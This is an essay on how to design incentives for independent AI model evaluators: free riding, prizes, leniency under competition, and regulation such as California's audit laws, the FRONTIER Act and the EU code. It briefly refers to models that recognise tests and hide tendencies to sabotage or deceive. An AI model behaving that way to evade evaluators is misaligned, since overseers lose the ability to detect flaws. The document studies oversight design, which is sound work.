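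All of this assumes that evaluators know what the others are doing, which confidentiality agreements may prevent. Five evaluators who each thought they were alone would do 400 days of testing between them. If each thought another evaluator was doing the testing, they would do none. A developer could prevent the second mistake by telling its evaluators who else is testing the model and for how long.

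### A prize for the first to find it

Now suppose the evaluators care only about money, and a $500,000 prize goes to whoever finds the flaw first. If they all search during the same weeks, an evaluator that does a quarter of the work has a quarter of the chance of being first. One that does e days therefore expects to gain

$500,000 × (e/E) × (1 − exp(−λE)) − $2,000 × e

An extra day makes it more likely that somebody finds the flaw. It also increases this evaluator's share of the total, at its rivals' expense. Setting the value of the extra day equal to its cost, when all N evaluators do the same amount, gives

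$500,000 × [(1/N) × λ exp(−λE) + (1 − 1/N) × (1 − exp(−λE))/E] = $2,000

With one evaluator, only the first term in the brackets remains, and E is 80 again. As N grows, the second term dominates. It represents the chance of winning a prize that a rival would otherwise have won, which is worth money to the evaluator but nothing to society.

| Evaluators | Days each, caring about harm | Total days | Days each, racing for the prize | Total days | Chance that a racer finds the flaw |
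|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 69 | 139 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 27 | 80 | 57 | 171 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 40 | 200 | 0.98 |
| Very many | almost 0 | 80 | almost 0 | 248 | 0.99 |

With five competing evaluators, total effort is already slightly above the 196 days that are best for society. As the number of evaluators grows, their combined spending on searching approaches their combined expected winnings, and expected profit falls toward zero.

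If competition leads to 248 days of work instead of the optimal 196, society is only about $40,000 worse off, because the extra days still make a discovery slightly more likely. The loss is larger when the developer ignores most findings (α = 0.1). The prize still attracts up to 248 days of work, but the optimal amount is only 115, and society loses about $170,000 from the excess.

Gersbach and colleagues reach the same limit in a different way. They consider a public bounty that anyone can join and in which everyone faces some minimum cost of searching. As the number of possible searchers grows indefinitely, the expected number who take part approaches a finite level. That level is 248 if each participant does one day's work, which costs $2,000 and has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. A bounty open to the whole world therefore doesn't guarantee that someone finds the flaw.

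Real evaluators probably want both to prevent harm and to get the credit. If half of the $500,000 came from avoided harm and half from a prize for being first, five evaluators would work about 123 days in total.

Another option is to pay every evaluator that finds the flaw independently. Two evaluators would then work 80 days each, and their combined 160 days would be fairly close to the best amount. Five would work 400 days in total, about twice the best amount. Whoever pays them would also have to stop them from sharing the answer, which is hard when the same people keep meeting at the same few companies.

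### Many shallow searches

In the model, five searches of 40 days are as good as one of 200. This is reasonable for a flaw that any tester might find by chance, but some flaws may appear only after a team has spent weeks learning how an AI model behaves on long tasks.

Suppose one team needs 60 days to find the flaw, though nobody knows this in advance. A lone evaluator working for 80 days finds it. Two evaluators competing for the prize work for 69 days each and also find it. Three competitors stop at 57 days and miss it. Five stop at 40 days each and all miss it, despite doing 200 days of work between them.

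A bigger prize, of about $750,000, could fix this by getting five racers to work for 60 days each, but most of those 300 days would repeat the same early steps. If the race were limited to two evaluators, they would find the flaw with 139 days of work.

Evaluators could also share their notes. Five nonprofits that care only about harm work just 16 days each, but they have no reason to hide anything, and their combined 80 days would be enough if each could pick up where the last one stopped. A prize for the first finder makes evaluators work much harder, but it also gives them a good reason to keep promising leads to themselves, which makes their work harder to combine.

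### When evaluators use different methods

Evaluators crowd each other out less when they search in different ways. In the earlier example of a model with a 50% chance of recognising every test, a lone evaluator worked for 46 days and had a 0.30 chance of finding the flaw. If four more evaluators join who use the same methods and care only about harm, the five still work a total of 46 days and still have a 0.30 chance of finding it. Even unlimited work could not raise that chance above 0.50.

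If each evaluator has its own methods, and these succeed or fail independently, two evaluators would work about 32 days each and have a combined 0.42 chance of finding the flaw. Five would work 16 days each, about 81 in total, with a 0.52 chance. Evaluators work more when their methods are independent because a rival's search is less likely to have made theirs unnecessary, and they also get more out of each day.

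If evaluators look for entirely different flaws, as SecureBio and Apollo mostly do, each would work its 80 days regardless of what the other did. Delaney and colleagues similarly advise funders of safety research to avoid duplicating what AI companies already do and to make different "bets".

Competing evaluators may still use similar methods, because they recruit from the same small pool of specialists and may rely on the same public tests and tools. A developer choosing a fifth evaluator should probably prefer one with an unfamiliar method to one that slightly improves on a method the other four already use.

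### Competing for the developer's business

Evaluators that sell their services compete for clients, and a client may prefer a lenient evaluator. Concern for reputation is supposed to prevent leniency, because an evaluator caught hiding a flaw would lose future work. But competition tends to reduce the profits from that work, which leaves evaluators with less to lose if they are caught.

Suppose reporting a serious flaw would cost an evaluator $200,000 in expected business from the developer. If it doesn't report the flaw, there is a 20% chance that the flaw becomes public and the evaluator goes out of business. An evaluator with few rivals and $2 million in future profits would lose an average of $400,000 by keeping quiet, so it reports the flaw. If competition has cut those profits to $500,000, keeping quiet would cost it an average of only $100,000, so it doesn't report the flaw.

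Credit ratings provide some evidence for this. Moody's and S&P dominated the American market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded between 1995 and 2006.

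Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch's market share was larger. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share, a typical difference in the data, went with a rating one notch higher (A instead of A−, for example) for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time, the figure was one in nine. The effect was stronger for companies with more debt, which gain more from a good rating.

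The ratings also became less informative. Companies that S&P considered speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safer when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. The link between ratings and the interest rates that investors demanded also weakened.

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition weakened the reward for a good reputation. They doubt that companies were shopping for the most lenient agency, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. A company could add a rating from Fitch but couldn't avoid the other two.

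Fitch's growth was not random, however, so something else about the industries it entered might have raised the ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no clear link between its growth and an industry's profits or borrowing. But when Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

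Evidence from credit ratings doesn't settle whether competition makes evaluators more lenient. Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and their colleagues studied companies in many countries and found that global rating agencies inflated ratings more after losing market power (HKUST, 2023). For government debt, the effect seems to depend on which competitor gains market share. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did.

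Competition sometimes improves quality. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that it made stock analysts better. Investors, not the companies being analyzed, indirectly pay these analysts, and short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. When a developer pays an AI evaluator to look for a rare tendency to sabotage, the evaluator's income comes from the company it is judging, and its mistakes take longer to show.

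A developer doesn't need lenient evaluators to get a clean report if it can choose which reports to publish. Suppose it gives five honest evaluators 20 days each, and each has a 67% chance of missing the flaw. There is an 86% chance that at least one will find it, but a 99.6% chance that at least one will report nothing. If the developer can block the other reports, the public sees only a clean report from an honest evaluator. This is a good reason to publish the number of evaluators a developer hired.

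### Garages that pass dirty cars

The pressure to please clients is easier to measure in car inspections, where the law requires a test and the driver chooses who does it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 inspection stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't compete on price. Most also repair cars, and a customer's repairs over the years are worth far more than the test fee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

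Each extra station within 0.2 miles raised the chance that a car passed by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only about 7% of cars failed, so one more rival meant that about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

Several comparisons suggest that the stations were cheating rather than just serving different cars. The 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when there were other stations nearby. Competition mattered for cars from 2000 and earlier, whose computerised test is easier to trick, but had almost no effect on newer cars. Recently opened stations also responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established ones did.

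Licences didn't prevent this. New York's inspectors made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010, at least one per station, and revoked or suspended 175 licences.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area. About half of the areas in the study had only one company. Thirteen areas got a new competitor through public tenders. The researchers used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to see how the existing companies responded.

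After a competitor opened, a car's chance of passing the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Its chance of passing the emissions test rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected half as many polluting cars. The effect was largest where the new station ended a monopoly. Stations became more lenient at least six months before their rival opened, apparently to build a reputation for easy passes. Air pollution in the affected areas rose by about 20%.

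The two studies are compatible, because once several stations are lenient, one more makes little difference. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competitors, they also found almost no effect. They recommend giving each area to a single company, chosen by competitive tender. This would do little harm to service, since the only quality measure they examined that improved with competition was inspection time, and shorter inspections may just have been less careful.

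The market for AI evaluators has few firms, so it looks more like Chile's than New York's, and a change from one firm to two could matter a lot. But a monopoly would protect an AI evaluator less than it protects a Chilean garage, because a developer that dislikes the only available evaluator can often go without one, while a driver can't legally avoid the inspection. A monopoly would also lose the benefit of different methods. That benefit is small when testing exhaust fumes, but in the example above, using different methods raised the chance of finding the flaw from 0.30 to 0.52.

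There is no good evidence yet that AI evaluators win work by being lenient. Most of their reports don't end in a pass or a fail, so a developer has less to gain from shopping around than a driver choosing a vehicle inspector. A developer that wants the public to believe it may even prefer a strict evaluator, because praise from a lax one is unconvincing. But this requires readers to be able to tell strict evaluators from lax ones, and most published evaluations have included too little information about effort and access for that.

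### Two auditors for one company

In a joint audit, two accounting firms examine the same company and sign one report. France has required this of public companies since 1966. Denmark required it from 1930 until 2005.

*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (2014) challenges the usual argument that two auditors are better than one, using a model in which each firm may leave work to the other. In the model, big firms can gather evidence more cheaply than small ones and lose more if the accounts turn out to be wrong. Two big firms together produce evidence exactly as precise as one big firm working alone, much as total effort in the evaluator example stays at 80 days. A big firm paired with a small one produces less precise evidence than the big firm would alone.

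The European Commission had hoped that pairing big audit firms with small ones would help the small ones grow. Research on real joint audits has found mixed results on both quality and fees. After Denmark stopped requiring joint audits, few companies kept a second auditor, and in 2009 only 19 of 182 had more than one. This suggests the companies didn't think a second auditor was worth the money, but they are not the people the audit is meant to protect.

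Forvis Mazars, an accounting firm that favours joint audits, quotes a 2021 paper by Biehl, Bleibtreu and Stefani which finds that quality is high and costs are low when both auditors have similarly high expertise. Free riding is most likely when their expertise differs. Both models imply that pairing an expert with a novice works badly. But they concern differences in how well two firms do the same job, so they aren't evidence against pairing a biology specialist with a deception specialist.

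Someone also has to decide how to divide the work. H2A's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* notes that French auditors sometimes split the work unevenly, which made the system less efficient, and that the old Danish law had no specific rule about sharing it. According to Forvis Mazars' *Joint audit series, part 1*, a 2021 British government proposal would have required the main auditor of a large listed company to give a smaller rival between 10% and 30% of the work. For AI, a fixed share like this would let a new evaluator gain experience without anyone depending on it for the most important tests.

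### Few evaluators and short visits

Free riding is probably a minor problem in pre-deployment testing at the moment, because few evaluators have time to do all the testing they want, so they have little room to cut back when others test too. Evaluators who care about harm would stop at a combined 80 days of work. Reaching that total would take four evaluators with one specialist and 20 business days each, or 20 evaluators with four days each, as SecureBio had on Astra. Until the total reaches 80 days, each additional evaluator adds its full working time.

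When visits are short, lack of depth is the bigger problem. Five evaluators with 20 days each do 100 days of work, but none of them finds a flaw that takes one team 60 days to find. If each needs ten days to learn the system, they spend half of their combined time learning the same things. One evaluator with 100 days would have 90 left for searching. A team of three could also do 60 days of work in a 20-day visit, but only if they could divide the task and combine what they learned.

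Free riding could become more important as embedded evaluators get months of access instead of days. Those working on the same risk might each assume another has checked the obvious things. They would also have more chances to talk to each other, if their contracts allow it.

There are so few evaluation organisations that if a developer barred even one from working for its rivals, those rivals would have noticeably fewer to choose from. Such exclusivity would also prevent an evaluator from recognising a flaw at one company that it had already seen at another.

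An exclusive evaluator also depends more on its client. In the earlier example, the nonprofit searched for 55 days when L, the value of the work it could lose, was $200,000. If exclusivity made the developer its only client and doubled L to $400,000, the nonprofit would do only the contract minimum. A contract that the developer can't end early would avoid this.

### Assigned evaluators, divided scope and repeat visits

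Evaluators gain nothing from a reputation for leniency if someone other than the developer assigns them. Random assignment was part of the package of reforms that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, recommend accreditation and a system for brokering relationships between evaluators and AI companies. A broker could stop developers from shopping around by making the final choice of evaluator. If it only introduced the two sides, developers could still shop around, and New York's experience suggests that accreditation alone wouldn't stop them.

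Sometimes a developer has a good reason to refuse an evaluator, such as a conflict of interest or a poor record of keeping secrets. Where a monopoly isn't politically possible, Barahona and colleagues suggest that the government assign each driver to a station but let drivers switch by trading permits or paying a tax. Permits would be hard to trade among a handful of AI developers, but each developer could have one free refusal a year and pay a fee for any others. The fee should go into a common fund, because an evaluator that received it would have a reason to provoke refusals.

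Evaluators assigned to the same job can still free ride on each other, and dividing the scope between them prevents this. If one evaluator is responsible for biological risks and another for sabotage, neither can leave its work to the other, and everyone knows who missed a flaw. That makes both reputation and clawbacks more effective.

If each evaluator covers only one area, they may miss dangerous flaws that span several. Under a strict division between software security and model behaviour, for example, evaluators might have missed CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which needed both. Dividing the work also makes overall safety depend on the weakest evaluator, since nobody else checks its area. The payer could keep most of the benefit of the division by reserving part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for a second evaluator to search across the boundaries or re-test an area without warning.

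Repeat visits suit evaluators whose work takes a lot of preparation. Suppose an evaluation lasts 20 days and a newcomer needs ten of them to learn the system. The newcomer has an 18% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 33% for an evaluator that already knows the system. A returning evaluator can also check whether the developer fixed the problems it found last time.

The drawback is that an evaluator that expects to return has more to lose by offending the developer, and the people who train the model may become familiar with its methods. A fixed term would help with the first problem. French company auditors, for example, serve six-year terms. If a developer couldn't dismiss an evaluator for three model releases, L would be close to zero until the last of them, and a newcomer could work alongside the old evaluator on that last release.

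## What laws ask of evaluators and developers

A government or a broker can assign evaluators and fix their terms only if developers have to accept both. Lawmakers in California, Washington and Brussels have started to decide how much developers must accept. Their rules affect how hard evaluators work by determining whether a developer must undergo outside testing, who chooses and pays the evaluator, whether the developer must respond to findings, and what an evaluator loses by missing a flaw.

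### California's registered auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing on September 9, 2026. One of them, AB 1405, will allow only auditors on a state register to conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered AI audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The definition seems to include checks on whether a developer follows the safety framework that an earlier California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish. It probably doesn't include attempts to jailbreak a model, so the law may not apply to much of what evaluators now do.

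The developer can choose and pay its auditor, and reasonable pay doesn't count as a conflict of interest. But an auditor must refuse the job if it has another tie likely to impair its objectivity. Accenture, which markets services built on Claude, might have trouble with this rule if it did a covered audit of Anthropic. An auditor also can't judge its own work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer on the matters under audit.

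The law bars anyone from negotiating for a job with a developer while auditing it. The rule would have excluded the evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic during METR's November assessment, if that assessment had been a covered audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after the audit, but the final law does not.

Where appropriate, the auditor's report must describe measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. It must also list anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in access or evidence. These disclosures would help outsiders tell a careful search from a lazy one, but under the law the report goes only to the developer, which can keep it private and doesn't have to respond.

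An auditor that breaks the law can lose its registration after written notice and a chance to correct the violation. Missing a flaw is not in itself a violation. A careless search might breach the duty to follow widely recognised industry standards, but that duty applies only where appropriate standards exist, and hardly any exist for detecting an AI model's hidden tendency to sabotage.

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential for auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. California's Government Operations Agency will designate them as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The final version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lets an IVO accept market rates from the company it assesses, but no payment that depends on the result. Like OpenAI's promise to its assessors, this rules out bounties and clawbacks. An IVO can lose its designation for conflicts of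 interest, misrepresentation, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, or conduct that casts doubt on its competence.

Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but hiring one may help them in court, because an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by the developer's AI. According to a law-firm overview on Mondaq, the exact meaning of this is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

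### The governor's order and its panel

On September 18, Newsom signed an executive order that brought the deadlines forward. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and finish its main work on the register by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). In the order, Newsom also asked for advice on whether to put independent auditors inside AI laboratories, require outside checks of developers' risk reports, and make developers build an emergency shut-off, but he did not impose any of these measures, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

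A panel of four experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, advised on the recommendations Newsom released on November 18. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

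The panel wants California to license auditors, revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors itself. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, a METR employee, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers to keep working with them.

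The panel also suggests funding CalCompute, a public computing project, through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors. This would work against the panel's other recommendations by making testing more expensive. In the worked example, a 10% surcharge would raise the price of a day's testing from $2,000 to $2,200, and a developer that would have bought 80 days would buy about 76. A charge based on the developer's investment in AI, like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose for their fund, would raise money without making extra testing more expensive.

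Some developers also support compulsory testing. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law requiring developers of advanced models to engage an independent evaluator, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions. Several technology trade associations opposed even SB 813.

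Starting December 7, California's legislators can introduce bills based on the panel's advice. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Compulsory testing may take longer, and a federal law could prevent it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and would sort their developers by size.

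| Developer | Threshold over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | Publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also keep a federally licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

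The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

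A very large developer would choose its own IVO from the licensed firms. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to disclose their funding sources. To get a licence, a firm would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry. METR's free use of developers' models might be a problem, depending on how strictly the Under Secretary interpreted that requirement.

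The developer would have to give its IVO timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records, which many outside testers now lack. The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe in writing what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations. Within another seven days, the IVO would give its opinion on whether that was enough.

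The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the safeguards were inadequate because the developer failed to act. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

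The bill would also stop states from placing new duties on developers in these areas, including outside auditing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This would probably block the compulsory testing that California's panel recommends. AB 1405 might survive, since its duties fall on auditors.

As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on July 23. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and that it is unclear what they will do about AI.

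### The European code and the Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, but not to hire outside testers. That second requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

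Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model, with two exceptions. One covers a model that is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the process. The other covers a developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. That developer must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

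The developer chooses the evaluator, and the code does not require it to answer each finding. The developer must, however, give the EU's AI Office any available reports by its evaluators, or explain why it had none. Evaluators need no licence, so they lose nothing under the code if they miss a flaw.

The second exception weakens the duty. A developer could offer ten days of access and a low fee, attract nobody suitable, and go ahead. Regulators would have to look at the terms of the offer to tell whether the search was serious.

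Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it directly or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require safeguards, restrict a model's sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An expert working for the Commission has no future contract with the developer to protect and reports to a body that can force a fix, so α could be close to 1.

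| | California's two laws | California panel's proposals | FRONTIER Act | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer undergo outside testing? | No | Yes | Yes, above the size thresholds | Signatories must, with exceptions |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Developer | Possibly the state | Developer, from licensed firms | Developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations |
| Must the developer respond to findings? | No | The state could order a shutdown in an emergency | Yes, in writing within 14 days | Not to each finding, but the Commission can require safeguards |
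| What can an evaluator lose by missing a flaw? | Its registration or credential, if it broke the rules | Its licence, if it lacked expertise | Its licence, unless it had warned the developer | Nothing specific |

### What a benefit in court would buy

SB 813 gives developers a reason to commission audits, but mostly audits that find little. In the earlier example where ignoring a known flaw adds $1 million to expected damages, a finding is worth an average of $125,000 to the developer. If an audit with no serious findings also cut the developer's expected damages by $50,000, a finding would forfeit that saving and be worth only $75,000. That is too little to justify even one day of auditing at $2,000, so the developer would buy the shortest audit that still counted in court.

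The minimum standard would therefore determine how much testing happened. If a standard required 80 days of work with full access, a developer that wanted the benefit would have to pay for 80 days. SB 813 directs the agency to set up standards working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what is practical, but their employers would gain from a lower minimum.

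Earlier drafts offered a much bigger reward. In the first, certification by an approved private body was a defence against liability. In a later one, it created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Both versions would have increased demand for audits, including lenient ones. Under the final wording, a judge can ask how thorough the audit was and what the developer did in response.

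AB 1405 could make that second question easier to answer. If a report lists a remedy beside each deficiency, an injured person who obtains the report can ask which remedies the developer applied. Like other evidence of what a developer knew, the list would raise α but discourage the developer from ordering a voluntary audit.

### Revocation as a delayed penalty

Losing a licence works like a clawback, where the penalty is the profit the IVO would have earned by keeping it. The expected penalty again has to be $500,000 to produce 80 days of work. If a missed flaw surfaces 10% of the time and the government then revokes the licence half the time, the licence has to be worth $10 million to the IVO.

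That is a lot for a small firm. An IVO with 50 testers working 250 days a year, each earning the firm $200 a day above costs, would make $2.5 million a year, so the licence would need to be worth about four years of profit. The FRONTIER Act would help by letting the Under Secretary order extra assessments, like the back-checks in Gujarat, to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. If repeating one evaluation in four raised the chance of exposure to 28%, a licence worth about $3.6 million would be enough.

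The exemption for IVOs that gave a warning is the best part of the design. Without it, an IVO could lose its licence because its client ignored a finding. It would then search less when the developer was unresponsive, as an evaluator paid only for fixed flaws would. The exemption would keep it searching for 80 days however unresponsive the developer was.

The exemption also covers warnings in later reports, so an IVO that discovers its own mistake can report it and keep its licence. An ordinary clawback would penalise the IVO for reporting the mistake. An IVO might still protect itself by recommending too much, since it doesn't pay for the remedies. A developer that receives 60 recommendations, most of them defensive, may take less notice of the important ones.

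A regulator may also find it hard to revoke a licence. If only two firms had licences, revoking one would leave the other with every client, so the regulator might hesitate even after a firm missed a serious problem. An IVO that expected this hesitation would have less reason to work hard.

### A duty to answer

The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to respond to recommendations, but generally not to follow them. Developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading responses. A developer could apparently comply with the law by replying that it intended to do nothing, unless the Under Secretary's rules required more or the danger was imminent enough for an emergency order.

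A duty to answer each finding is weaker than a duty to fix it, but it costs much less. Some findings probably go unfixed because nobody at the developer gets round to considering them. Suppose this happens to a fifth of findings, so that α in the main example is 0.4 instead of 0.5. The nonprofit would work for 69 days, and the average harm avoided would be $3 million. Making the developer consider every finding would raise the average harm avoided to $4 million. Writing an answer might take five days of staff time, or $10,000, and the developer would make only the extra fixes it thought worthwhile.

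A written refusal can also embarrass the developer. If each refusal costs the developer $1 million in trouble with regulators, α again rises to 0.75, compared with 1 under a duty to fix everything. If every finding were correct, the duty to fix everything would be better for society, with a net benefit of $8 million per finding instead of $6.4 million.

But evaluators make mistakes. METR withdrew or softened several objections after Anthropic answered its questions. If half of all reports were wrong and the developer had to act on them anyway, it would waste an average of $2 million on each wrong report. The average net benefit per report would fall to $3 million, compared with about $3.2 million if the developer could reject wrong reports at no cost by explaining the error. With these numbers, a duty to fix is better only if more than about 55% of reports are right.

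A duty to answer is also easier to enforce, because a court can see whether a letter arrived within 14 days, whereas experts might argue for months about whether retraining had removed a model's tendency to deceive. To discourage responses without substance, the bill requires the IVO's opinion on each one and lets the Under Secretary order a check on whether the developer did what it promised.

However, the public would see only part of this exchange. The developer would have to publish a summary of the assessment and a redacted copy of the report, but its response and the IVO's opinion of that response would go to the government. The bill makes the assessment materials sent to the government exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Publishing the responses too, with the same redactions, would take almost no extra work and would make refusals more embarrassing.

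### Too few licensed firms

The market for IVOs would be tiny. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts the number of very large developers at roughly five. An IVO that lost one client would lose about a fifth of the market, and IVOs competing for so few clients may be tempted to be lenient.

The supply of evaluators could be small too. Only a few dozen organisations evaluate AI models, and some would not qualify as independent or would not want to apply. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for creating the office of the Under Secretary in a single line among the definitions. The Under Secretary would have to write the rules for frameworks, licences and assessments within 180 days.

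A reluctant developer would benefit from delays in licensing IVOs. The duty to hire one would begin no sooner than a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first IVO with capacity for a client, and would never begin if none were licensed. A shortage of evaluators also excuses developers under the European code, so in both systems a developer could benefit from hiring away specialists who might otherwise have tested its models.

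Supporters reply that licensing private firms is the quickest way to build capacity. Policy Gradients argues that the bill draws on the industry's specialists, who have more capacity than the government. The Commerce Department, it argues, would set the criteria and step in only when a danger is imminent. Fathom, which also sponsored SB 813, likes that the bill licenses competing organisations instead of writing one testing method into law, and that the government can remove those whose work fails in practice.

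The reply about capacity is fairly strong. Two reports a year on each of five developers, with 196 days of searching for each report, would take 1,960 days of work a year, which about eight full-time people could do. If every report had to cover ten risks, each as difficult as the flaw in the worked example, about 80 people could do it. The bill also lets an IVO subcontract to specialists as long as it remains responsible for the result. SecureBio, for instance, could test for biological risks without its own licence, though it would have to meet the same standards on independence and confidentiality.

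The reply about competition is weaker. Competition between IVOs would improve their methods only if developers wanted the best verifier, and a developer choosing its own verifier might prefer a lenient one. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency, but only if the verifier has enough future profit to lose and the regulator is willing to act. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity and their independence. Congress could use those reports to decide whether the government should assign verifiers instead of letting developers choose them.
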